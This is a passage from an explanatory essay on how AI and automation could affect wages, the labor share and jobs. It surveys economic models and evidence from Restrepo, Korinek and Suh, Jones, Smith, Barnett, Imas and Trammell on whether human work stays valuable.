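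If people can learn a lot at work, the model has two possible long-run outcomes at the same price of AI. In the better one, juniors have plenty to do, many become good managers, and those managers keep creating tasks. Cheaper AI improves this outcome. In the worse one, companies automate so many entry-level tasks that few people become skilled, and cheaper AI reduces learning further. At the extreme, newcomers learn nothing at work, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap.

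Companies make about the same profit in both outcomes, so they have little reason to prefer the one that is better for workers. A company also bears the cost of training juniors, and its competitors can then hire them. In the better outcome, juniors are paid less, so automating their work is less worthwhile, but people do better over their careers.

Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidize companies at the same rate for creating new tasks. They oppose a general tax on AI because it would discourage both automation and the creation of new tasks.

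Some evidence supports parts of this model. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI learned less. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) found that companies more exposed to AI agents later advertised fewer jobs, with most of the decline in jobs below senior level. He used 34.8 million job postings by American public companies and measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price follows the weekly token use of agents on OpenRouter.

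A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicted 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over six months and 3.2 percent over nine. In the six months after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, it predicted 4.7 percent lower growth. General AI use did not predict fewer postings after Tsyvinski accounted for agents, which suggests that agents replace more hiring than chatbots do. But share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and companies whose shares follow news about AI may have had other reasons to hire less.

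Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Afrouzi and colleagues assume that people do the newest tasks and AI takes over the oldest ones first. Their better outcome depends on this assumption. If agents can do a new task within months of a manager creating it, newcomers get little practice, no matter how many tasks managers create.

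## What happens to wages if compute can do every task?

New tasks help workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than AI. Suppose AI could learn any kind of work, including jobs that nobody has invented yet. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the theory of new tasks with Daron Acemoglu, has worked out what would then happen to pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, concludes that people would still work, that their combined wages would be at least as high as before AI, and that nearly all income would go to the owners of compute anyway. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

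### An hour of work, measured in compute

The model uses the same equation for every kind of work:

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

*X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the number of hours people spend on it, and *Q* is the compute used. *α* (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's time. If replacing an hour of nursing takes 4 units of compute, then 100 hours of nurses' time and 400 units of compute provide 200 hours of nursing.

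Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with some finite amount of compute. That amount can be too large for using AI to make sense. For example, an AI therapist might need so much compute to make up for not being human that people would go on seeing human therapists. For physical work, compute (*Q*) also includes the energy that machines use. Restrepo assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

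The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. The arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics could be supplementary.

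### Why AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work

David Ricardo used comparative advantage in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. Applied to AI, the theory seems to imply that AI would do some jobs and leave the rest to people.

A hypothetical economy with only two jobs, farming and nursing, shows where that logic fails. People can work 100 hours in total. Output is the square root of the product of farming hours and nursing hours, so both jobs are bottlenecks. Replacing an hour of farming takes 1 unit of compute and replacing an hour of nursing takes 4, which gives AI a comparative advantage in farming.

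| Compute available | Output | Combined wages | Labor share | Combined wages if AI can't nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 316 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 |

With 400 units of compute or less, AI farms and people nurse, as Ricardo would predict, though people also farm if compute is very scarce. But people's hours are fixed, so if AI kept only farming as compute grew, the economy would get more food but no more nursing. With 4,000 units of compute, output would be only 632 if AI only farmed, but it is 1,100 if 1,800 of those units go to nursing. People still work only as nurses, because an hour of their time saves the most compute there, but AI now does more than four-fifths of the nursing.

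Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory allows for this. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods, and its costs determine their prices.

Once AI does some of both jobs, output equals 0.25 × (compute + 400), where 400 is the compute that people save by doing 100 hours of nursing. Before that point, people's work and compute multiply each other, so extra food makes every nurse's hour more valuable. Afterward they add, so another thousand units of compute raise output by 250 and leave nurses' wages unchanged. Wages stop at 100 while output keeps growing, so the labor share falls toward zero. Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any number of jobs and almost any way of combining them, as long as doubling all the inputs doubles output.

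Supplementary work doesn't change this result. Suppose a painter can make a portrait in one hour, and AI can make it with 50 units of compute. Customers will hire the painter as long as the portrait costs less than 50 units of compute, and switch to AI if it costs more. Some people could therefore do the same jobs forever, but their wages would stay below the cost of the compute needed to do their work.

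In *Discussion*, a comment published with Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that his definition of AGI is stricter than it needs to be. They doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, for instance, because spectators care about human effort. But they point out that output can keep growing as long as AI does enough of the other work.

### What the cap might be in dollars

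A worker's wage in this model can't exceed the price of compute times the amount needed to replace that worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Matching that would take 10 to 1,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the cap would be $20 to $2,000 an hour, or $40,000 to $4 million for a 2,000-hour year. If the rental price fell to 20 cents, the cap would be $2 to $200 an hour. The bottom of that range is well below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25.

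The brain may be a poor guide to how much compute a task needs. AI costs about $12 per hour of freelancer time replaced, based on the earlier estimate of $360 for each freelance project an agent completes. That is already below the $20, though agents still fail at most of those projects. In Restrepo's model, the cap on wages depends on the task in which a worker is hardest to replace, and nobody yet knows what it would cost to have AI do that task in most jobs.

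The price of compute matters just as much. In the model, it falls until AI does all the bottleneck work and then levels off. In the two-job economy, it drops from 0.5 to 0.25 per unit and stays there. We don't know where the real price would settle, so the model is a better guide to the labor share than to the level of wages.

Even the labor share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites an estimate from 2023 that the world's chips could do about 10²¹ operations per second. Eight billion brains do about 80,000 times as much, at the lower estimate of a brain's computing power. If replacing a person took a brain's worth of compute, the world's compute would have to grow by that factor before the labor share fell to half. That is about 16 doublings, or 23 at the higher brain estimate. If AI can do the work with less compute, the labor share falls sooner.

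The hosts of the economics podcast Empiricrafting, who discussed the chapter, expect that work with a social or physical side will probably keep the labor share above zero for centuries. One of them gave a 71 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

### The no-AI zone

Restrepo's most surprising result is that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer than they were before it arrived. To prove this, Restrepo imagines that after AGI arrives, 1 percent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to an area without AI and work the way people used to.

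1. These workers produce 1 percent of what the whole workforce produced before AI, which was equal to 1 percent of the old wage bill.
2. The rest of the economy loses what they were contributing. In a competitive market that is what they were earning, or 1 percent of the new wage bill.
3. Competitive markets already get as much output as possible out of the available people and compute, so the move can't raise total output.
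4. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the gain, and the new wage bill must be at least as large as the old one.

Once AI can do both jobs in the two-job economy and has enough compute, an hour of work produces 0.5 in a no-AI zone and earns 1 outside it.

The proof assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need fields and electricity, they have to take them from the AI economy. A data center might produce far more with the same land than the workers could. The rest of the economy would then lose more than the workers' wages when they move, and those wages can fall below the old level. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AGI would also help people find more energy and make better use of land. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though workers who own no land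 could be worse off.

The proof also compares AGI with an economy that has no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that going from today's partial automation to full automation could still leave workers worse off. In the last column of the table, AI can farm but not nurse, and with 4,000 units of compute the nurses earn a total of 316. Once AI can also nurse, they earn 100, which is twice what they earned without any AI but less than a third of what they earned when AI could only farm.

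The loss could be large in a more realistic model. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy where people do each task until machines can do it, with starting values chosen to give workers 66 percent of income. The wage begins at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5 once machines can do everything. That is exactly what people would earn in this model with no automation, so Restrepo's guarantee would hold even though workers would lose nearly two-thirds of their pay.

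### A gradual change or a sudden one

Restrepo considers two extreme paths to AGI. In the first, AI knows how to do many tasks but compute is scarce. Companies automate a task only when compute becomes cheap enough, starting with the tasks that need the least of it. Workers move gradually from automated tasks to the others they can do. Their pay may fall for a while, but it never changes abruptly, and total wages rise throughout. The nurses in the example follow this path if AI can do both jobs from the start, and their combined pay rises from 50 to 100 and stays there.

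In the second path, compute is plentiful, but no one has yet found the algorithm that would let AI do the remaining tasks. People who do those tasks become very well paid because everything else is abundant. Their pay drops at once when a developer releases a system that can do the last of their tasks. The drop is larger if the breakthrough comes later, when there is more compute. The nurses lose 68 percent of their pay if there are 4,000 units of compute, and 90 percent if there are 40,000.

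Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with a shortage of compute delaying the automation of some tasks for a long time. Microprocessors got 52 percent faster a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4 percent faster a year from 2015 to 2018. They also cite a study's estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in many of the jobs computer vision can already do, even if the cost of the technology fell by half every year.

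Those figures are for general-purpose processors and image-recognition systems. Language models have become cheaper much faster, partly because of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023, those algorithms had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute, while more efficient hardware had the same effect as using 45 times as much. So for office work, a shortage of compute probably won't delay automation for long once AI has learned a task, and the sudden path seems more likely. Physical work also needs robots, which take time to build.

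### If some tasks always stay with people

Everything so far assumes that AI eventually learns every task. Korinek and Suh also ask what happens if it doesn't. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume AI automates the least demanding first. If there is a most difficult human task, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is always a harder task, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

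Suppose AI takes over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. The values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations imply these long-run results:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 percent a year, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and each of those tasks has more machine output to go with it. Above 9 percent, people crowd into the remaining tasks faster than the economy can build machines to complement them. Above 18 percent, there are soon so few human tasks left that some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine would earn. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumption that a machine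 produces half its own value every year, which is a high figure.

Wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the supply of machines is ten times the supply of labor. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent, which would give workers little warning.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, AI automates 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries. In the second, AI can do every task after 20 years, and in the third, after 5. Wages collapse before full automation in both scenarios, after about three years in the third, and output then grows by 18 percent a year. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but a long tail remains.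 Wages collapse early and start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

The main question is whether human work has a maximum difficulty. One reason to think so is that the brain has finite computing power. Korinek and Suh also doubt that new occupations help workers. They think a new job such as writing prompts for AI combines small tasks that people already did, such as describing a goal, reading the result and judging it. Once AI can do all of those tasks, it can do the new job too.

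### Slow growth from weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks the remaining tasks will hold back growth for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate very fast, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls the tasks that limit everything else *weak links*.

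The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much weak links limit output. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that now make up a tenth of costs, output would rise by only about 11 percent unless people also did more of the other tasks.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this kind to American data. They estimate that 87 percent of the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950. Moving tasks from people to machines raised productivity this much because machines have been getting better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

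If AI continues this pattern, Jones and Tonetti find that growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means growth speeds up until the model no longer applies.

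These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and a summary of a talk they gave on earlier results at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, put the delay at 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, American output is 32 percent higher by 2030. Wages for thinking work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are higher.

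Restrepo and Jones don't disagree about where the economy would end up. A weak link is a bottleneck task that AI hasn't learned yet. Until AI learns it, the people who do that work can share in the growth, as the nurses do in the last column of the table. Jones's evidence about how long that period might last comes from decades when machines had no general ability to learn new tasks. If AI agents learn them much faster, the calibration based on the computer industry may be the better guide.

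In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the computer scientist Leonard Wossnig simulates near-complete automation, with robots taking over about 95 percent of routine tasks and AI about 99 percent of thinking tasks. Workers start with roughly 75 percent of income. Their share settles at about 40 percent if no new human tasks appear, and at about 60 percent if new tasks roughly balance the automated ones.

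People who do so few tasks can still earn 40 percent of income because Wossnig assumes that machines are poor substitutes for the remaining human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. That work therefore becomes very valuable as machines multiply. The result would no longer hold if AI did the last 1 percent of tasks too. Wossnig also sets the number of new tasks by hand, so the simulation can't show whether they will appear. In a version with unemployment, up to half of the workforce is out of work when there are no new tasks, and 10 to 20 percent when new tasks keep pace.

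### Could a shortage of compute keep wages rising?

The best-known optimistic argument assumes that AI will be better than people at everything. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which the economics writer Noah Smith first published in 2024, gives an example in which one unit of compute can spend an hour either seeing a patient, which is worth $1,000, or doing electrical engineering, which is worth $2,000. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in the same hour. It still makes sense for the doctor to see the patient, because the compute produces more value doing engineering.

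Restrepo's model implies a limit on how much this doctor could earn. The AI is five times as good at seeing patients, so an hour of the doctor's work replaces a fifth of a unit of compute. That much compute could earn $400 in engineering. If doctors charged more than $400 for the hour, companies would make more money by moving some compute from engineering to medicine. So the doctor's pay can double to $400 an hour, but it can't go higher unless compute becomes more valuable.

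Smith expects a unit of compute to become more valuable as compute becomes abundant. As AI makes society richer, people spend more, which raises the value of AI's best uses, and Smith thinks this can go on without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of compute falls until it levels off, because companies with more compute do more engineering and each additional project is worth less.

One of Restrepo's extensions gives Smith some support. If AI also does scientific research, better technology makes every unit of compute more productive, which raises the wages that depend on that productivity. Technology grows at the same rate as compute divided by *β* (beta), which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20 percent a year and *β* is 2, technology and wages grow 10 percent a year and output grows 30 percent. Workers' share of income would still shrink toward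 zero, even though they would get much richer every year.

When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that it had only claimed that good jobs were possible. The argument works if something limits AI without limiting people. Chips meet this condition because people don't need them, but energy and land don't, because people need those too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they competed with motor vehicles for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them, and they lost. Smith therefore favors laws that stop data centers from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

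Smith also gives a reason this may not be urgent. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy seems to make compute expensive.

### Wages too low to live on

Matthew Barnett thinks competition for land and energy will eventually determine what happens to wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive in the next 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will in the next 100.

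The argument starts from *returns to scale*, the amount by which output grows when all the inputs grow together. If someone could copy the whole Earth, with every worker, machine and field, output would double. But AI companies can copy only the workers and machines. Suppose that with land fixed, a 10 percent increase in labor and machines raises output by only 9 percent. If AI increases both a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold, and an hour of work earns half as much as before. After a millionfold increase, it earns a quarter.

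Better technology can make up for this. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, because AI would speed up research, and that wages could rise for a while even after companies deploy AGI widely. But technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the shortage of land and energy pushes wages down.

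Before the Industrial Revolution, a shortage of land kept most people's wages near what they needed to survive. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because workers would die and labor would become scarce. With AGI, Barnett argues, the lower limit on wages would instead be the cost of running an AI, which could eventually be less than the cost of feeding a person. Comparative advantage implies that there is always some work for a person to do, but the pay for that work might not cover food.

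At today's efficiency, enough chips to match a human brain would use far more energy than a person does. Ten H100 chips, enough at the lowest estimate, draw about 7 kilowatts, or 56 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour day. A person needs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of food a day. AI would have to do the same work with less than a twentieth as much energy to undercut people on energy alone. Better algorithms might achieve that, as they already have for some tasks, and better chips would help too.

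Korinek and Suh get a similar result from a model with a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for 10 percent of output. They add it to their most optimistic scenario, in which AI automates only 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year and wages would otherwise rise forever. With the resource included, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, people have lost their advantage over machines, even though some tasks still need them. The model leaves out improvements in technology, which are the main reason Barnett expects wages to hold up at first.

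Wages are only one source of income, though. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse, because they would have other income, such as investment returns. Investment returns help people in proportion to what they own. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing what it earns. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. In that case, workers might not even receive the competitive wages that Restrepo's model assumes.

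## Will richer customers pay for work done by people?

In Restrepo's model, workers can't earn more than it would cost to have compute do their work. That limit doesn't apply when the customer insists on a person. Parents who want a human piano teacher for their child won't switch to an AI teacher just because it costs less. How much this helps workers depends on what share of their money customers spend on such work.

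In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case that richer customers will spend a lot on work done by people. He argues that as AI makes most products cheap, people's incomes will buy more, and they will spend a growing share on goods and services that are worth more because a person provided them. Imas calls this the *relational sector*. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, performers and tailors, and overlaps with what Restrepo calls supplementary work. Education, care, hospitality and local services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

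Imas thinks workers' share of national income may well shrink, but claims it will stay well above zero because spending and jobs in rich countries will move toward the relational sector.

### What a family does with its savings

Suppose a family spends $30,000 a year on things AI and machines could make, and $20,000 on people's time, such as childcare, music lessons and restaurant service. At $25 an hour, the $20,000 buys 800 hours. If AI halves the price of the machine-made things, the same purchases cost $35,000 instead of $50,000, and the family has $15,000 to spare.

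| | Machine-made things | People's time | Hours of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30,000 | $20,000 | 800 |
| Family buys 43% more of everything | $21,400 | $28,600 | 1,143 |
| Family also shifts toward people as it gets richer | $19,300 | $30,700 | 1,227 |

In the second row, the family's tastes haven't changed, but the share of its budget that pays for people has risen from 40 to 57 percent. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer workers per shirt, so concerts get more expensive compared with shirts and take up more of the budget. People who pay for schools and hospitals usually complain about this, but Imas calls it "a feature, not a bug" because jobs remain in the work that machines don't speed up.

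The third row adds the effect of income. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates from American household surveys that a family whose total spending rises by 10 percent buys about 4 percent more farm products, 8 percent more manufactured goods and 12 percent more services. The row is based on the assumption that demand for people's time responds to income as demand for services in general does.

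The family now spends over 50 percent more on people's time, but workers as a group may still earn less. Suppose that 60 percent of the $30,000 the family used to spend on machine-made things went to wages for factory staff, programmers and shop assistants. Workers then received $38,000 in total from the family's spending. If AI takes over all the work behind the machine-made things, they receive $30,700. The relational sector grows while the labor share falls, which Imas allows for.

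Baumol's mechanism may also be weaker when AI drives the productivity gains. Musicians' pay rose over the last two centuries because they could have taken better-paid jobs elsewhere. If AI eliminates many of those other jobs, the people who held them will look for work in childcare and restaurants, and hourly pay there could fall. At $20 an hour, the family's $30,700 would buy 1,535 hours. More people would have work, but their combined pay would be the same.

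### Did income or prices move workers in the past?

Baumol's effect works only as long as services performed by people are hard to automate. But if people want more of these services as they get richer, specifically because people perform them, Imas's argument holds even where AI could provide a cheap substitute.

Comin and colleagues studied 39 countries, from Ghana to the United States, over the decades after the Second World War. They estimated how much of the movement of workers between farming, manufacturing and services came from rising incomes and how much from changing prices. For the shift between farms and factories, income accounted for 98 percent of the movement and prices for 2 percent. For the shift between factories and services, income alone accounted for 84 percent and prices alone for 27 percent. The two add up to more than 100 because incomes and prices moved together.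 After giving prices the benefit of the doubt, Comin and colleagues attribute at least 73 percent to income. (Imas's figure of over 75 percent matches a 2019 revision of the paper.)

The 73 percent figure depends on the method. An earlier study of the United States by the economist Timo Boppart let the effect of prices change as the country got richer, and found that income and prices mattered about equally. The 73 percent is also a share of the changes the model predicts, and the model fits the move into services less closely than the move out of farming.

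A bigger problem for Imas's argument is that a service doesn't have to be done by people. Banking and phone plans are services, and so is tax preparation by an AI agent. Comin and colleagues show that richer people want more services, but until recently almost every service needed people to provide it.

Household budgets give more direct evidence. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. Hubmer concludes that economic growth raises demand for labor through this spending, while technology reduces it.

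### Would customers pay more for a human maker?

Imas thinks the demand for human work will be hard to satisfy, because people want things more when others can't have them. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with a custom T-shirt. Each of 118 people wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered more bought the shirt at that price, so nobody gained by writing a false number. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying. The median offer from the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everybody could buy, and the average offer was nearly 50 percent higher.

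In a later experiment, 100 people online made offers for a print of a painting. Their median offer rose from $4 to $6 if 40 of them would be barred from buying. The near doubling that Imas's essay describes fits only the half of the group who liked exclusion, whose median offer rose from $5 to $9. About a fifth offered less when others were barred.

These experiments did not concern AI or who made the product. Companies can make machine-made goods exclusive too. Limited-edition factory-made sneakers already sell at markups of 800 to 1,000 percent over similar pairs. Exclusivity may also limit the number of jobs. Imas and Madarász calculate that a seller who paid at least $2 to produce each print would earn more by turning away 40 of the 100 customers. If most of that cost is an artist's time, the artist would earn more by working less, and assistants would have less work.

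The link to AI comes from newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and of an AI-made print by 21 percent. Imas and Mandel think people see anything AI makes as easy to copy, however few copies exist. In a June 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described what seems to be the same experiment, comparing one copy with 500, and said the number of copies made no difference for AI art. Both accounts could be right if the 21 percent gain was small enough to be chance, and in either case the human-made print gained more.

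Surveys are a poor guide to what people pay for human-made work. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. But Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which people read half of a story and could then give up some of their participation payment to read the rest. Those who knew AI had written it found it less authentic and less evocative. They still paid as much as the other readers, although 40 percent of participants had said they would pay less for an AI-written story.

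The premium also depends on customers knowing who made the work. Columbia Business School reports that in one exercise, people valued art labeled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labeled as human-made. Without any mention of AI, they didn't value the human work more highly. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyzes a test in which 11,123 people judged whether pictures were by people or AI. The two pictures most often named as favorites were both by AI, and people who loved an AI picture tended to think a person had made it. If buyers can't tell, sellers have a reason to pass off AI work as human, and honest artists need a way to prove they made theirs. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation.

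Imas's best-known business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, then reversed course and added baristas. Chief executive Brian Niccol said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups had led more customers to stay. This is a good sign for baristas, but ceramic cups and better seats require little work from anyone, and customers may just have wanted shorter lines.

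### From art to therapy

A patient who wants a human nurse doesn't gain anything if other patients can't have one, so we can learn little about care or teaching from the exclusion experiments. Imas gave a different reason in the June discussion, that people value empathy and human contact for their own sake. That seems plausible for therapy and childcare. But insurers, governments and employers often pay for these services, unlike art prints, and they may care less about human contact than the patient does.

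Customers might want a person for only a small part of the job. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. Imas said that if patients will pay extra for a human doctor to explain the diagnosis, the job belongs in the relational sector even if AI does everything else. In the formula from the legal example, the time spent explaining sets a minimum for the human share of each visit. Unlike the time spent checking a contract, this time may not shrink as AI improves, because the patient is paying for the conversation. But if explaining the diagnosis takes a tenth of the doctor's time, patients would have to make ten times as many visits to keep every doctor busy.

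AI could also get better at the conversation, and in Restrepo's therapist example, enough compute could make up for the AI not being human. Some people may already prefer an AI that is available at 3 a.m. and never responds impatiently. In the June discussion, Imas suggested that the preference for people might last because those who have it are more likely to find partners and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Evolution would take many generations, while AI therapists are improving every year.

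Photography is a useful precedent for AI replacing part of a craft. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas recounts how cameras took over portraits after 1839. Many portrait painters lost their livelihoods, while other painters stopped copying reality and developed Impressionism and the styles that followed. Most people who had commissioned portraits apparently cared more about getting a likeness than about having a painter make it. People who buy product descriptions from freelancers probably also care more about the text than about who writes it.

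Pay in these jobs may also be very unequal. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns expects people to form many small communities of taste, each with a few stars. The best reviewer of fountain pens can serve every enthusiast online, which leaves little demand for the tenth best. Nurses and nursery teachers are safer from this because each can look after only a few people at a time.

### New things to buy

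Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks Imas leaves out the new products that AI will help invent. In the June discussion, Trammell imagined an economist in Mongolia centuries ago trying to predict how people would spend their money once machines did much more of the work. People could buy horses, yogurt and yurts, or pay singers. The economist might have reasoned that people can use only so much yogurt, so they would end up spending nearly everything on singers. Instead, people got much richer and spent their money on things that didn't exist before, and the share that goes to singers is still close to zero.

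In the family example, the family might spend the $15,000 it saves on a household robot, a drug that slows aging and other products that nobody sells today. The family would still buy 800 hours of people's time. If AI made everything else, workers would receive $20,000 of the family's spending, down from $38,000.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell made the related point that today's rich can choose only from today's products. This weakens Imas's argument that we can learn about the future from what billionaires buy now, such as handmade clothes and art. For example, the habits of a medieval English lord with 40 times the average income wouldn't have told us how much of a $40,000 budget a modern American spends on human services.

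Singers may be a poor stand-in for the relational sector, though. Earlier in the discussion, Imas called ballerinas and other performers the wrong comparison and used a doctor's job instead. Services as a whole kept growing throughout the decades that Comin and colleagues studied, even as factories produced new goods such as televisions, cars and computers.

But Trammell also pointed out that no product's whole supply chain has ever been fully automated. Even in American computers and electronics, only about half of the money goes to the owners of machines and other capital, and the rest goes to workers along the supply chain. So in the past, a family that bought a television instead of a concert ticket still paid workers, but it won't if AI and robots run the entire supply chain.

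Trammell doesn't think the outcome is certain. If people quickly tire of machine-made things, prices could fall faster than output grows. For example, if machines make ten times as much and the price falls to a twentieth, people spend half as much on machine-made things and have more left to spend on work done by people. But Patel noted that renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs more now than it did three years ago, because better models have made each chip more useful.

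### Who will have the money?

The family in the example kept its $50,000 income while prices fell. If AI cuts the family's income to $30,000, the family can't afford its old purchases even at the new prices. People's time is a luxury in this example, so the family would cut back on it more than on other things, buying about 665 hours instead of 800. The income effect that Imas relies on would then reduce demand for people's work instead of raising it.

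The timing could be especially bad if AI replaces workers without making things much cheaper. If the price of machine-made things falls by 5 percent instead of half, the family saves only $1,500, and people who lose their jobs are much worse off. Trammell considers this possible but unlikely to last, because AI good enough to replace so many people should also make the economy grow fast.

When wages fall, the money goes to the owners of AI companies and other capital, who could spend it on hiring people. In earlier work, Imas asked what it would take for workers' lost incomes to shrink the economy. The owners would have to run out of things they wanted and also stop investing, which Imas and Trammell agree is very unlikely. But investing doesn't have to employ anyone if robots build the data centers. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most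 of his wealth in Meta's stock.

Trammell expects the people who save most to end up with most of the wealth. Suppose two people start with $1 million each and earn 10 percent a year. One spends 8 percent of their fortune every year on services done by people, and the other spends 1 percent. After 50 years, the first has $2.7 million and the second has $74 million. Their combined spending on these services has fallen from 45 percent of their income to about 12 percent. But it has grown from $90,000 to about $960,000 a year, so workers could get a much smaller share of the economy and still be paid more.

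Imas doubts that savers will dominate in this way. Historically, rich people have given money to libraries and other causes, partly to be admired, and their saving ended when they died. Trammell replied that some people want influence or monuments without limit, and that their heirs or foundations spent the money in the past, but a trust managed by AI might not.

Imas's argument is least encouraging for poorer countries, as the essay acknowledges. Many of them depend on making goods for rich countries. If AI lets rich countries make those goods at home, garment workers in Bangladesh lose their customers, and they can't sell childcare to families in Chicago without moving there. Demand for services in their own countries would be strong, but only if incomes rose first. Comin and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in spending goes with 13 percent more spending on services in Tanzania,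 compared with about 10 percent in the Netherlands.

Trammell therefore thinks poorer countries should buy shares in the companies that will profit from AI, either through a national fund or by helping citizens to invest. He thinks they should do this even before retraining workers, because AI could arrive too quickly for retraining to help. Countries with little savings can't buy many shares, though, and Patel suspects that Nigeria owns very little of Anthropic or of the chipmaker SK Hynix. Imas hopes that free AI models will let such countries skip a stage of development, much as many Nigerians went straight to banking by phone.
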